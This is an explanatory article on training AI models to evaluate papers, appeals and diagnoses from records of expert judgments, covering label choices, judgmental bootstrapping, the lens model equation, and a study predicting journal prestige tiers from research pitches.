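# Training AI judgment on records of expert disagreement and rejection

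## What the records contain and how a model learns from them

Journals, courts and hospitals keep records of expert judgments. A conference stores the reviews of papers it rejected, a court of appeals publishes a dissent alongside the majority opinion, and a hospital files the notes of a doctor who disagreed with a colleague's diagnosis. Researchers train AI models on such records to evaluate new papers, cases and patients. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems, older than today's chatbots, that predicted a paper's acceptance from its abstract and metadata; around 2023, models began to read full manuscripts and write full reviews.

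A record here is what an institution keeps of one past evaluation: the item judged, the votes or scores, the reasons and the decision. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides, and the verdict is the decision at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, such as citations, a new offence or the course of an illness.

### Work that no machine can check

AI has advanced fastest on work that a machine can check. Software can test a program or verify each step of a formal proof, so a developer can generate many attempts and reward those that pass. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) contrasts this with choosing which untested ideas deserve attention, where no such test exists. The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, make a similar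 distinction within peer review. They describe judging whether a paper's claims are correct as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work, and judging whether its finding is significant as "entirely subjective". They add that the true impact of research often becomes clear only years later.

Judgment is also in short supply. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and relied on 18,054 reviewers. The chairs now complain that AI tools let people produce papers they cannot verify themselves, and that the tools have poor taste in research questions. Gong and colleagues doubt that writing the field's standard into a model's instructions would be enough, because much of the standard is tacit. No single editor could spell it out, but a field applies it fairly consistently over thousands of decisions, and the records of those decisions preserve the results.

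### A paper with scores of 3, 6 and 8

A paper that ICLR rejected in 2025 might have received ratings of 3, 6 and 8 from three reviewers. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), each reviewer wrote a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, and gave separate scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence. The record also contains the authors' replies, any discussion that followed and the final decision. The overall rating had to be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. ICLR moved to even numbers from 0 to 10 in 2026, so anyone who pools the years has to convert the scores.

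Nearly all of this is public. ICLR releases the submissions and reviews of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers, and the reviews carry a licence that permits reuse. Other conferences release less. NeurIPS, also a machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of accepted papers but releases those of rejected papers only if their authors agree. A model trained on its public files would learn only from the rejections that authors chose to release.

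Even ICLR's record is incomplete. The reviewers stay anonymous, and their closing discussion with the area chair, the senior reviewer who handles the paper, is private. The scores may not be the original ones either, because the conference website shows only the latest version of each review. Kargaran and colleagues therefore had to copy the scores when they were released and again after the authors had replied. In 2025, 23 percent of scores rose between the two copies, and a move from 6 to 8 was among the most common changes. Reviewers could also see one another's ratings by then, so the final 3, 6 and 8 are not three independent opinions.

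The 2026 record has a larger gap. A malicious user scraped and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its state before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and asked newly assigned area chairs to infer how it would have ended. That year's scores and verdicts therefore come from different stages of the evaluation.

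### A two-to-one appeal

In the U.S. federal courts of appeals, a panel of three judges, normally drawn at random, reviews the decision of a lower court or agency. According to the U.S. Courts website, the panel hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. It works from the existing case record and the parties' written briefs, and in more than 80 percent of appeals it hears no oral argument. This makes an appeal an unusually self-contained training example, because a model could in principle read almost everything the judges read.

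The court posts its opinion online. If the vote is two to one, the judge in the minority may, but does not have to, write a dissent, according to the Judicial Learning Center's *The Appeal Process*. There is no public transcript of the meeting where the judges vote. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, describe "dissent aversion", in which a judge who disagrees with the majority sometimes votes with it anyway. Some decisions are therefore recorded as unanimous even though a judge disagreed. They found fewer dissents in courts of appeals with heavier caseloads, and more where the judges were ideologically diverse.

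An appeal also has no later outcome to show whether the decision was right, as the course of an illness can for a diagnosis. A higher court may reverse the panel, but a reversal is another verdict, and the Supreme Court hears fewer than 100 cases a year, while the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000.

### A changed diagnosis

Suppose a doctor diagnoses lung cancer and proposes an operation. The patient asks a cancer centre for a second opinion, and a specialist there rereads the scans, decides the cancer is at a different stage and recommends another treatment. Changes this large are not rare. Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients* reports a completely different final diagnosis for 21 percent of 286 referred patients. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) covers 120 second-opinion cases at Memorial Sloan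 Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York. The centre's files held the outside doctor's records, any repeated or additional tests, notes from the new consultation and, for complex cases, advice from a board of specialists.

These records are not public, and the researchers worked under the supervision of the hospital's ethics board. Many of the records are also incomplete. The study most often excluded patients because their files lacked a well-documented first treatment plan, without which nobody can tell what the second doctor disagreed with. The study did not collect outcomes. Physicians read the files and estimated how each change would affect a generic patient in that situation. The finding that 42 of the 120 patients could expect to benefit is therefore also an expert judgment, and Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing physicians might have favoured their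 own institution.

Doctors also withhold some disagreements. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites interviews in which Dutch cancer specialists avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationship with the referring physician. The review also found that patients who seek second opinions tend to be younger, better educated and insured, though not in every study. A model trained on these patients' files would learn little about other patients.

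### Five labels from one paper

A label is the answer that training teaches a model to give for an example. Someone has to extract the label from the record, and there are at least five possible labels for the rejected paper.

The simplest label is the decision to accept or reject. It reflects whatever the area chair weighed besides the scores, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless paper. Whoever builds the training set must also choose whether a withdrawn paper counts as a rejection. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which is 39 percent of those that received a decision and 27 percent of all valid submissions.

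The mean score is 5.67. A paper with scores of 5, 6 and 6 has exactly the same mean, although its reviewers hardly disagreed. To keep that difference, a researcher can use the spread of the scores as a label. Kargaran and colleagues measure it as the average gap between pairs of reviewers:

$$D = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|$$

Here $n$ is the number of reviewers and $s_i$ is the score from reviewer $i$. For scores of 3, 6 and 8, the gaps are 3, 5 and 2, so $D$ is 3.33. For scores of 5, 6 and 6, $D$ is 0.67.

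Another way to keep the disagreement is a soft label, which gives the share of experts behind each answer. The two-to-one appeal becomes two thirds for one side and one third for the other. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, built such distributions from doctors' grades of eye photographs and reduced each one to a single number, the chance that two grades drawn from it would differ:

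$$U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

In this formula $p_k$ is the share of experts who gave answer $k$. The appeal scores 4/9, or 0.44, and a unanimous decision scores 0. The measure doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are, so ratings of 3, 6 and 8 get the same score as 5, 6 and 8. Raghu and colleagues therefore also used the variance, which gives more weight to large disagreements.

A comparison label records only which of two papers is better. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes a model trained on such pairs. Comparisons don't depend on what a score of 6 means, which may vary between reviewers and from year to year, but they still need a rule for deciding which paper is better. If ICLR accepted the paper with scores of 5, 6 and 6, that paper wins when the rule uses the verdict but ties when it uses the mean score.

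The written reasons are the most informative label because they include the objections behind a score of 3, which the number alone omits. Wu and colleagues describe OpenReviewer, a model trained on 79,000 expert reviews to write reviews itself. However, a reviewer may write down the reasons that are easy to state and leave out the ones that mattered.

### How training uses a label

A large language model is first trained on huge amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. Gong and colleagues paired 4,479 short descriptions of management research ideas with the prestige tier of the journal that had published each work. For each description, the model assigns a probability to every possible tier. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the recorded tier. The loss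 is 1.20 when $p$ is 0.3 and falls to 0.51 when $p$ is 0.6.

A model can still learn to be unsure from single answers. If it cannot tell 100 papers apart, and the gatekeepers accepted 40 of them, its average loss is lowest when it gives each paper a 40 percent chance of acceptance. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of experts who gave each answer. These are different kinds of doubt, because the experts may have agreed about all 100 papers for reasons missing from the model's input. Raghu and colleagues note that their model received only the photograph of the eye, while doctors also had information such as the patient's medical history.

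In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a test or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require a recorded answer to copy. For code, the score can come from running the tests. For a research paper, developers need a substitute, such as a reward model, which is a model whose scores are used to train another model. Wu and colleagues describe CycleReviewer, which learned to mimic human reviewers' scores, and CycleResearcher, which writes manuscripts and was trained with CycleReviewer's scores as its reward. If CycleReviewer learned the reviewers' prejudices along with their standards, CycleResearcher will learn to write manuscripts that satisfy both.

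### Predicting a verdict and judging well

A model trained on verdicts learns to predict verdicts, which may be useful to an author who wants to know a paper's chances. But a high score for predicting verdicts does not establish that the model judges papers well. Suppose that gatekeepers decide 80 of 100 papers correctly. A model that predicts every verdict scores 100 percent against the record but is right about only 80 papers. A better judge, right about 90, would match the record on somewhere between 70 and 90 papers. Anyone who ranked the two by agreement with the record would pick the worse judge. Gong and colleagues recognize this distinction and treat the publication tier as a proxy, "not as ground-truth quality".

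How much an expert's verdict can differ from the right answer depends on the field. In medicine, whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the doctor wrote. In law, the verdict partly determines the right answer, because a court of appeals binds the lower courts in its circuit and later panels apply its precedents. Research is somewhere in between. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what reviewers think, but the ICLR chairs think that a research community is partly defined by its taste in problems.

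### Four views of what to learn

Gong and colleagues argue for imitation because a field's accumulated decisions hold a standard that a model can learn, even though single reviewers are noisy. The main objection is that the model also learns the gatekeepers' errors, above all their institutional bias, meaning error that runs in the same direction across many decisions and so survives averaging. Others would rather train on what happened later. *ReviewGuard* (2026) combines fine-tuning on peer reviews with reinforcement learning towards citations, though Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the prestige of the venue and the authors' networks. Another view is that the disagreement itself is worth learning. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the vote counts of the European Court of Human Rights and argue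 that a model should recognise the cases on which judges are divided, as well as predict which side won. Much of the dispute is about how much expert disagreement is label noise, the variation that would change if equally qualified people judged the same case again. Averaging loses little if most of the disagreement is noise, but it destroys useful information if experts differ in their values or in how they read the evidence. Training on outcomes has a different problem, since a gatekeeper's refusal often prevents the outcome from occurring. All these approaches also depend on who may use the records, which is a far easier question for ICLR's reviews than for a patient's file.

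## Why a model of an expert can outperform the expert

Around 1970, long before language models, psychologists showed that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments often predicted more accurately than the expert did. Robyn Dawes, one of them, named the method bootstrapping because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps. According to Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001), many researchers now add the word "judgmental" because statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something else.

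The formula can outperform the expert even though it contains no information about what actually happened in any of the cases. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) attributes this to the expert's inconsistency. Boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions lead the same clinician to rate the same patient differently on different occasions. Those differences have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula always gives the same answer to the same input, so if it captures how the clinician weighs the evidence, it applies the clinician's policy without that inconsistency.

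Goldberg proposed the method for use when outcomes are unknown. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Where good outcome data exist, Goldberg thought researchers should fit the formula to the outcomes and ignore the expert's ratings.

### The lens model equation

To build a model of a judge, a researcher first describes each case by a few numbers, called cues, such as test scores. The judge rates the cases, and the researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the ratings. A second weighted sum, fitted to the outcomes, shows how the judge should have weighed the same cues. The lens model equation, which Tucker put into this form in 1964, relates the two:

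$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every symbol is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weighs the cues in the best proportions.
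- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the outcomes that the weighted sums miss. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum can't express, such as a telling combination of symptoms.

Now replace the judge with the judge's own formula. The cues predict the formula's ratings perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The model's accuracy, $r_m$, is therefore $G R_e$. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the advantage of the model:

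$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss from discarding the judge's knowledge that the formula can't express. The model outperforms the judge if the gain is larger than the loss. A careful judge can also have a low $R_s$, because faithfully following a complicated rule leads to judgments that depart from a weighted sum. If the rule works, $C$ will be high and the judge may outperform the model.

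A language model can represent far more complicated rules than a weighted sum, so it may lose less of the expert's knowledge. But if it is trained on too few examples, it can also memorise the expert's random errors.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the idea on a task with known answers. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patients' 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

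The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model of a clinician reached 0.31. The best weighted sum for predicting the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Of the 29 models, 25 (86 percent) were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Goldberg had fitted and tested these models on the same patients, which could have inflated their accuracy. But when Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79 percent of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians.

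The equation shows where the 0.03 came from. For the average clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08:

$$r_m = 0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$$

$$\text{gain from consistency} = 0.31 \times (1 - 0.77) = 0.07$$

$$\text{knowledge lost} = 0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64 = 0.05$$

So removing inconsistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, but the formula lost most of that gain by missing patterns that the clinicians recognized. In one group of 181 patients, where $C$ was 0.19, this knowledge mattered more than consistency, and the average clinician scored 0.20 to the average model's 0.13.

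The gap between 0.31 and 0.46 came entirely from $G$, because the models were already perfectly consistent. The clinicians had weighted the scores wrongly, and the models copied their weights. Imitation closed about a sixth of the distance between the average clinician and the best formula. Closing the rest required data on the patients' actual diagnoses. Even a crude formula that Goldberg had derived earlier, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate clinician.

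Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, while a formula fitted to the average correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove and still lost some of the clinicians' knowledge. The advantage of the pooled model is that it needs no clinicians once it is built, while the average needs ratings from all 29 for every new patient.

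### Random weights

Dawes studied admissions to the psychology PhD program at the University of Oregon. As Armstrong describes it, a formula fitted to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants correlated 0.78 with those decisions, and the committee admitted nobody whom the formula placed in the bottom 55 percent. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the formula predicted the faculty's later ratings of students better than the committee did, with a correlation of 0.25 compared with 0.19.

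This is weak evidence by itself. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could calculate the committee's correlation from only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The faculty also rated only students the committee had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

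Dawes first explained the formula's success much as Goldberg had, by saying that the committee followed valid principles, but poorly. Dawes (1972) took this back in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." Dawes now doubted whether the expert's weights mattered at all. A research assistant had built 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks, with the direction of each cue fixed in advance and its weight drawn at random. Dawes also tried putting the cues on a common scale and giving them all the same weight. The table shows how well the formulas' predictions correlated with the outcomes.

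| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

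Random weights beat the average judge in all four tasks and roughly matched or beat the models of the judges. Equal weights did better than random weights, and beat the fitted formula in three tasks because the samples were too small to estimate the best weights reliably.

The exact weights matter little. Suppose the right formula counts the first of two unrelated cues twice as much as the second, and a judge does the reverse. The formula's scores and the judge's still correlate 0.80, and they correlate more strongly if the cues tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do. Almost any formula that uses the right cues, and counts each in the right direction, will therefore do fairly well as long as it is consistent. Much of the success of bootstrapping seems to come from this consistency, and little from the expert's way of weighing evidence.

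One exception was a laboratory task in which people judged the worth of ellipses from their size, shape and colour. Models of these judges reached 0.89, compared with 0.84 for random weights. The judges had practised for 11 days and learned the correct answer after every trial, which is feedback that few editors or admissions committees get.

Someone still has to choose the cues and know whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the cues. In one study Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the coded features did predict survival. If peer review works the same way, reviewers' separate scores for soundness and contribution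 could be more useful than their overall rating.

Equal weighting isn't an option for a model that reads text, because a manuscript doesn't come with a short list of numbers that everybody knows should raise or lower the prediction. The model has to learn what to look for, and experts' decisions may be the best available guide. Dawes's result undermines the claim that experts weigh evidence well, but their decisions may still reveal which evidence is relevant. The linear studies couldn't test whether they do, because the researchers had chosen the cues beforehand.

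### How large the gain is

Later reviews confirm that models of judges usually outperform the judges, though often by little. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 task settings from five decades of research. On average, judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and their models' predictions had a correlation of 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. It was larger when the outcome was predictable and the judges were inconsistent, and smaller when the judges had a chance to learn the task.

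*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which the judges received feedback, since real decision makers rarely get it. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models' average gain over the judges was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13, and in 10 of the tasks there was no gain. The average was 0.00 in medicine and 0.14 in psychology, although the psychology figure includes gains of 0.73 and 0.67 from one study of eight students. For experts, the average was 0.03, with an interval that included zero.

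Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and other flaws. The average gain rose to 0.23, and experts now benefited slightly more than novices. They consider the corrected figures more accurate, but the reversal leaves the effect of expertise unsettled. Records from journals, courts and hospitals contain expert judgments, so a model trained on them could gain almost nothing from consistency alone.

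Some results also depend on how researchers prepare the cues. Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and their models 72 percent, so bootstrapping appeared to have failed. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had extreme values, and 72 percent of the models beat their loan officers. According to Dawes, a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80 percent of the time, better than both the officers and their models.

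### Errors that experts share

Language models can gain from pooling experts' judgments as well as from consistency. A language model normally picks its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has assigned. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it choose the most probable answer almost every time. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that when all the experts judge the same range of cases, a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers can't beat the best expert, because its expected score is their average. But at low temperature, the model's answer amounts to a majority vote, which can score higher than any of the experts.

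Suppose three experts each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A model that reproduces the mix of their answers is right 70 percent of the time, but the majority answer is right 78 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is also right only 70 percent of the time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for this gain to occur.

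The same condition applies to scores. Suppose that a reviewer's score $s$ for a paper has three parts:

$$s = t + b + e$$

Here $t$ is the score the paper deserves, $b$ is an error that all reviewers share, and $e$ is the reviewer's own error, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If the reviewers' own errors are independent, the average of $n$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

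The second part shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first stays the same. A model that learns the reviewers' average perfectly will therefore score the paper at $t + b$. More training data of the same kind won't help, because every new score contains the same $b$.

Consistency can make a shared error more harmful. For example, a journal might accept papers that score 6 or more, while its reviewers mark unfamiliar work down by two points on average. If an unfamiliar paper deserves a 7 and each reviewer's own errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of reviewers will still give it at least a 6 by luck. A model that perfectly predicts the reviewers' average score will give it a 5 every time, so papers like this are never accepted, even though the model's average squared error is 4 and a typical reviewer's is 6.25. Armstrong remarks that researchers with new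 findings should hope the review system is unreliable, citing experiments in which reviewers were biased against surprising findings.

Shared errors also appear in the bootstrapping studies. Armstrong describes 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness was unrelated to actual assaults. In the Israeli army, interviewers' ratings of 26,197 conscripts correlated 0.230 with later disciplinary offences, slightly better than the 0.216 for models of the interviewers. The interviewers had favoured independent recruits, and the models applied that preference without exception, though Armstrong sees no reason why independence should prevent disciplinary trouble.

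Experts can agree with one another and still make such errors. In a 1917 study, experienced judges rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and their ratings were largely the same. A model of a typical judge matched these ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the harvest, because the judges had given too much weight to the length of the ear. Finding this mistake required data on the yields as well as the ratings.

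## Training on where work was published

Goldberg and Dawes had to choose the cues before they could model a judge, but a language model can find its own cues in the text. Researchers can therefore use one to test whether a field's past decisions reveal what the field values. Gong and colleagues did this in eight social sciences by training language models to predict, from a short description of a research idea, the prestige of the journal that had published it. The best model in each field was right between 55.0 and 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In management, the trained models also outscored a panel of journal editors.

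### From an article to a labelled pitch

The fields are management, economics, business and finance, communication, political science, psychology, public administration and sociology. In each, the researchers sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They rated the 19 management journals themselves, with advice from other specialists. For example, they rated *Administrative Science Quarterly* exceptional and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* limited. In the other fields, specialists nominated journals and the researchers checked the nominations against citation statistics and existing rankings. They then gave each article its journal's tier.

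A large language model condensed every article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, covering the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. It left out the results, the authors and the journal, and was instructed not to make weak ideas sound better. One pitch describes an experiment on whether recruiters think less of job applicants who list video gaming on their CV than of those who list volleyball. The trained model has to work out from a pitch like this whether the study appeared in a leading journal or a minor one.

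The training sets ranged from 2,094 pitches in sociology to 5,593 in economics. Each pitch came with a single tier label and no reviews, scores or votes. The researchers held back 120 management pitches and 200 from each of the other fields for testing, with equal numbers from each tier. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took about 72 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

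| Field | Training pitches | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

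These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Gong and colleagues picked the best model in each field by its score on the test itself. In sociology, the other two trained models reached only 51 and 54 percent. Still, all 24 trained models scored at least 25 percentage points higher than their untrained versions, and 35 points higher on average. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between fields, since psychology had fewer than half as many examples as economics.

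### Editors and untrained models

Gong and colleagues used a human panel only for management, where 48 editors and editorial board members rated the test pitches, about three to a pitch. The average editor was right 36.2 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 41.6 percent of the 89 pitches where it had a clear winner, while the best trained model scored 59.2 percent on all 120 pitches. Averaging the probabilities of two trained models gave a score of 62.9 percent on the same 89 pitches. This pair was right about 32 pitches that the majority vote got wrong, and wrong about 13 that the vote got right.

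Adding more raters didn't close the gap. A second panel of 174 junior researchers gave each pitch about 21 ratings, and their majority vote was correct on 40.8 percent of the 103 pitches without a tie. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten raters.

However, the editors and the models had different tasks. The survey asked editors to rate the quality of each idea, but the researchers counted a rating as correct only if it matched the journal's tier, so an editor who thought a leading journal had published a dull idea was marked wrong. Training had also given the models thousands of examples of where the boundaries between tiers lay. Part of the editors' difficulty was in placing these boundaries. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (kappa = 0.047), but they agreed moderately about which pitches were better (0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near agreement).

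The trained models predict which journal published a pitched paper better than editors' quality ratings do. This doesn't show whether the models would make better editors, and real editors read the whole manuscript, not just a pitch.

The untrained models did worse than the editors. In March 2026, Gong and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and gave them written criteria for novelty and usefulness. Their mean accuracy was 31.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 called 87 percent of the pitches strong, and six of the models never used the lowest tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 38.8 percent, but it occasionally reproduced text from the benchmark, so it may have seen some of the material before. The gap with the editors was smaller when the 11 models voted, with the models reaching 38.6 percent and the editors 41.6.

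### A tacit standard or a familiar topic

Gong and colleagues think the trained models learned the field's tacit standard, which no single editor could spell out. They call it "collective tacit knowledge", a term from the sociologist Harry Collins. On this account, examples succeeded where written criteria failed because the examples contain a standard that nobody can write down.

They also point out that their four management models, built on different base models, agreed with one another (kappas between 0.50 and 0.60) far more than the editors did. But models trained on the same labels would also agree if they had all learned the same shortcut.

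The journal lists suggest that this shortcut could be a pitch's topic, which can reveal its label because many journals cover one subject and every journal belongs to one tier. Psychology has only four strong journals, including *Psychological Methods* and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. Its limited journals include *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model that rated pitches on statistical methods as strong and pitches on religion as limited would score well without judging the ideas. Two of the four exceptional journals mostly publish literature reviews, which are also easy to recognise. Gong and colleagues flagged the review journals for separate checks, but the single-subject journals raise the same problem.

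Economics fits this pattern too. The best model for economics was right 97 percent of the time when it answered "fair" and 91 percent when it answered "limited". Those tiers contain the *Journal of Economic History*, *Agricultural Economics* and an actuarial journal. The model found only 46 percent of the articles from the five exceptional-tier journals, which are hard to identify by topic because they publish on all of economics.

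An untrained model, however capable, has had no chance to learn these associations, so its failure is weak evidence about its judgment. In a related case, Gong and colleagues excluded a version of their instructions that named the journals in each tier, because the untrained models matched pitches to journals by topic and style instead of evaluating the ideas. Training on journal tiers could teach a model to do the same.

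The researchers attribute psychology's high score to the field's more standardised publishing conventions and sharper boundaries between tiers, though they acknowledge they haven't measured this. The score is itself a reason for doubt, because journals also decide on the basis of results, execution and writing, which the pitch mostly leaves out. Even a perfect judge of ideas should therefore misplace many articles, but a score of 85.5 percent leaves room for very few.

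Gong and colleagues also tested the management-trained models on pitches from the seven other fields. The version built on GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 percent and the three smaller ones 32 to 33 percent, so most of what they had learned was specific to management. This result would be expected if the models used topic as a shortcut, but also if each field had its own standard.

The other test shortened the pitches to between 40 and 60 words, removing much of the theory and the claimed contribution. The GPT-4.1 version fell from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, which still beat the editors' vote on full pitches. The version built on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, barely above its untrained counterpart. Gong and colleagues conclude that the larger model learned to evaluate ideas and didn't simply memorise the style of the longer descriptions. The result is evidence against reliance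 on style, but a 50-word pitch still reveals the topic. Comparing pitches on the same topic from different tiers would be a better test.

### Training with written reasoning

The trained models in the table answer immediately with a tier. Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two management models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward was 1 for a correct tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier, and 0 for any other tier or when the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the final answer. After up to a week of training on eight high-end chips, these models scored 40.3 percent, well below the 55.0 to 59.2 percent of the four management models that learned directly from labels.

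Gong and colleagues relate this to psychological research in which people made worse judgments when they had to explain them. If the standard is tacit, a model that must justify its answer may talk itself out of a good one. Accuracy did drop when the reasoning and the answer diverged. But the two methods differed in more than the reasoning. The reward for near misses, for instance, favours the middle of the scale. A model with no idea of the right tier can expect 0.40 from answering strong or fair and only 0.325 from answering exceptional or limited:

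$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0.3 = 0.40$$

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.325$$

The experiment shows that this form of reinforcement learning did worse than learning from labels. It is weaker evidence that reasoning itself harms judgment.

### Choosing between two pitches

The four-tier test measures both how well a model can tell better-placed work from worse and how well it can estimate how much work belongs in each tier. A model that ranked all 120 management pitches perfectly but called every one strong would score 25 percent, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to calling every pitch strong.

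Gong and colleagues ran a second test that requires only the ability to rank pitches. They showed models 300 pairs of management pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch in each pair was stronger. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.2 scored 78.7 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3 percent and the untrained GPT-4.1 76.0 percent. The trained GPT-4.1 scored 84.3 percent, although its training had contained no comparisons. Untrained models that did very poorly on the four-tier test could evidently still rank pitches fairly well.

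By a rough estimate, about half of what GPT-4.1 gained from training on the four-tier test came from learning to use the scale. The estimate assumes that the tiers are equally far apart, that a model's errors are normally distributed, and that it puts a quarter of the pitches in each tier. A model that gets 76.0 percent of the comparisons right would then place about 43 percent of pitches in the correct tier, and one that gets 84.3 percent right would place about 53 percent correctly. The trained GPT-4.1 scored 55.0 percent on the four-tier test, close to the estimated 53, but the untrained version scored only 32.5 percent, well below the estimated 43.

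The rest of the gain is probably real, and it was largest for closely matched pitches. When one pitch came from a fair journal and the other from a strong one, the trained model was right 84 percent of the time and the untrained models 66 to 70 percent. When the choice was between a strong journal and an exceptional one, the trained model was right 64 percent of the time and the untrained models 50 to 56 percent.

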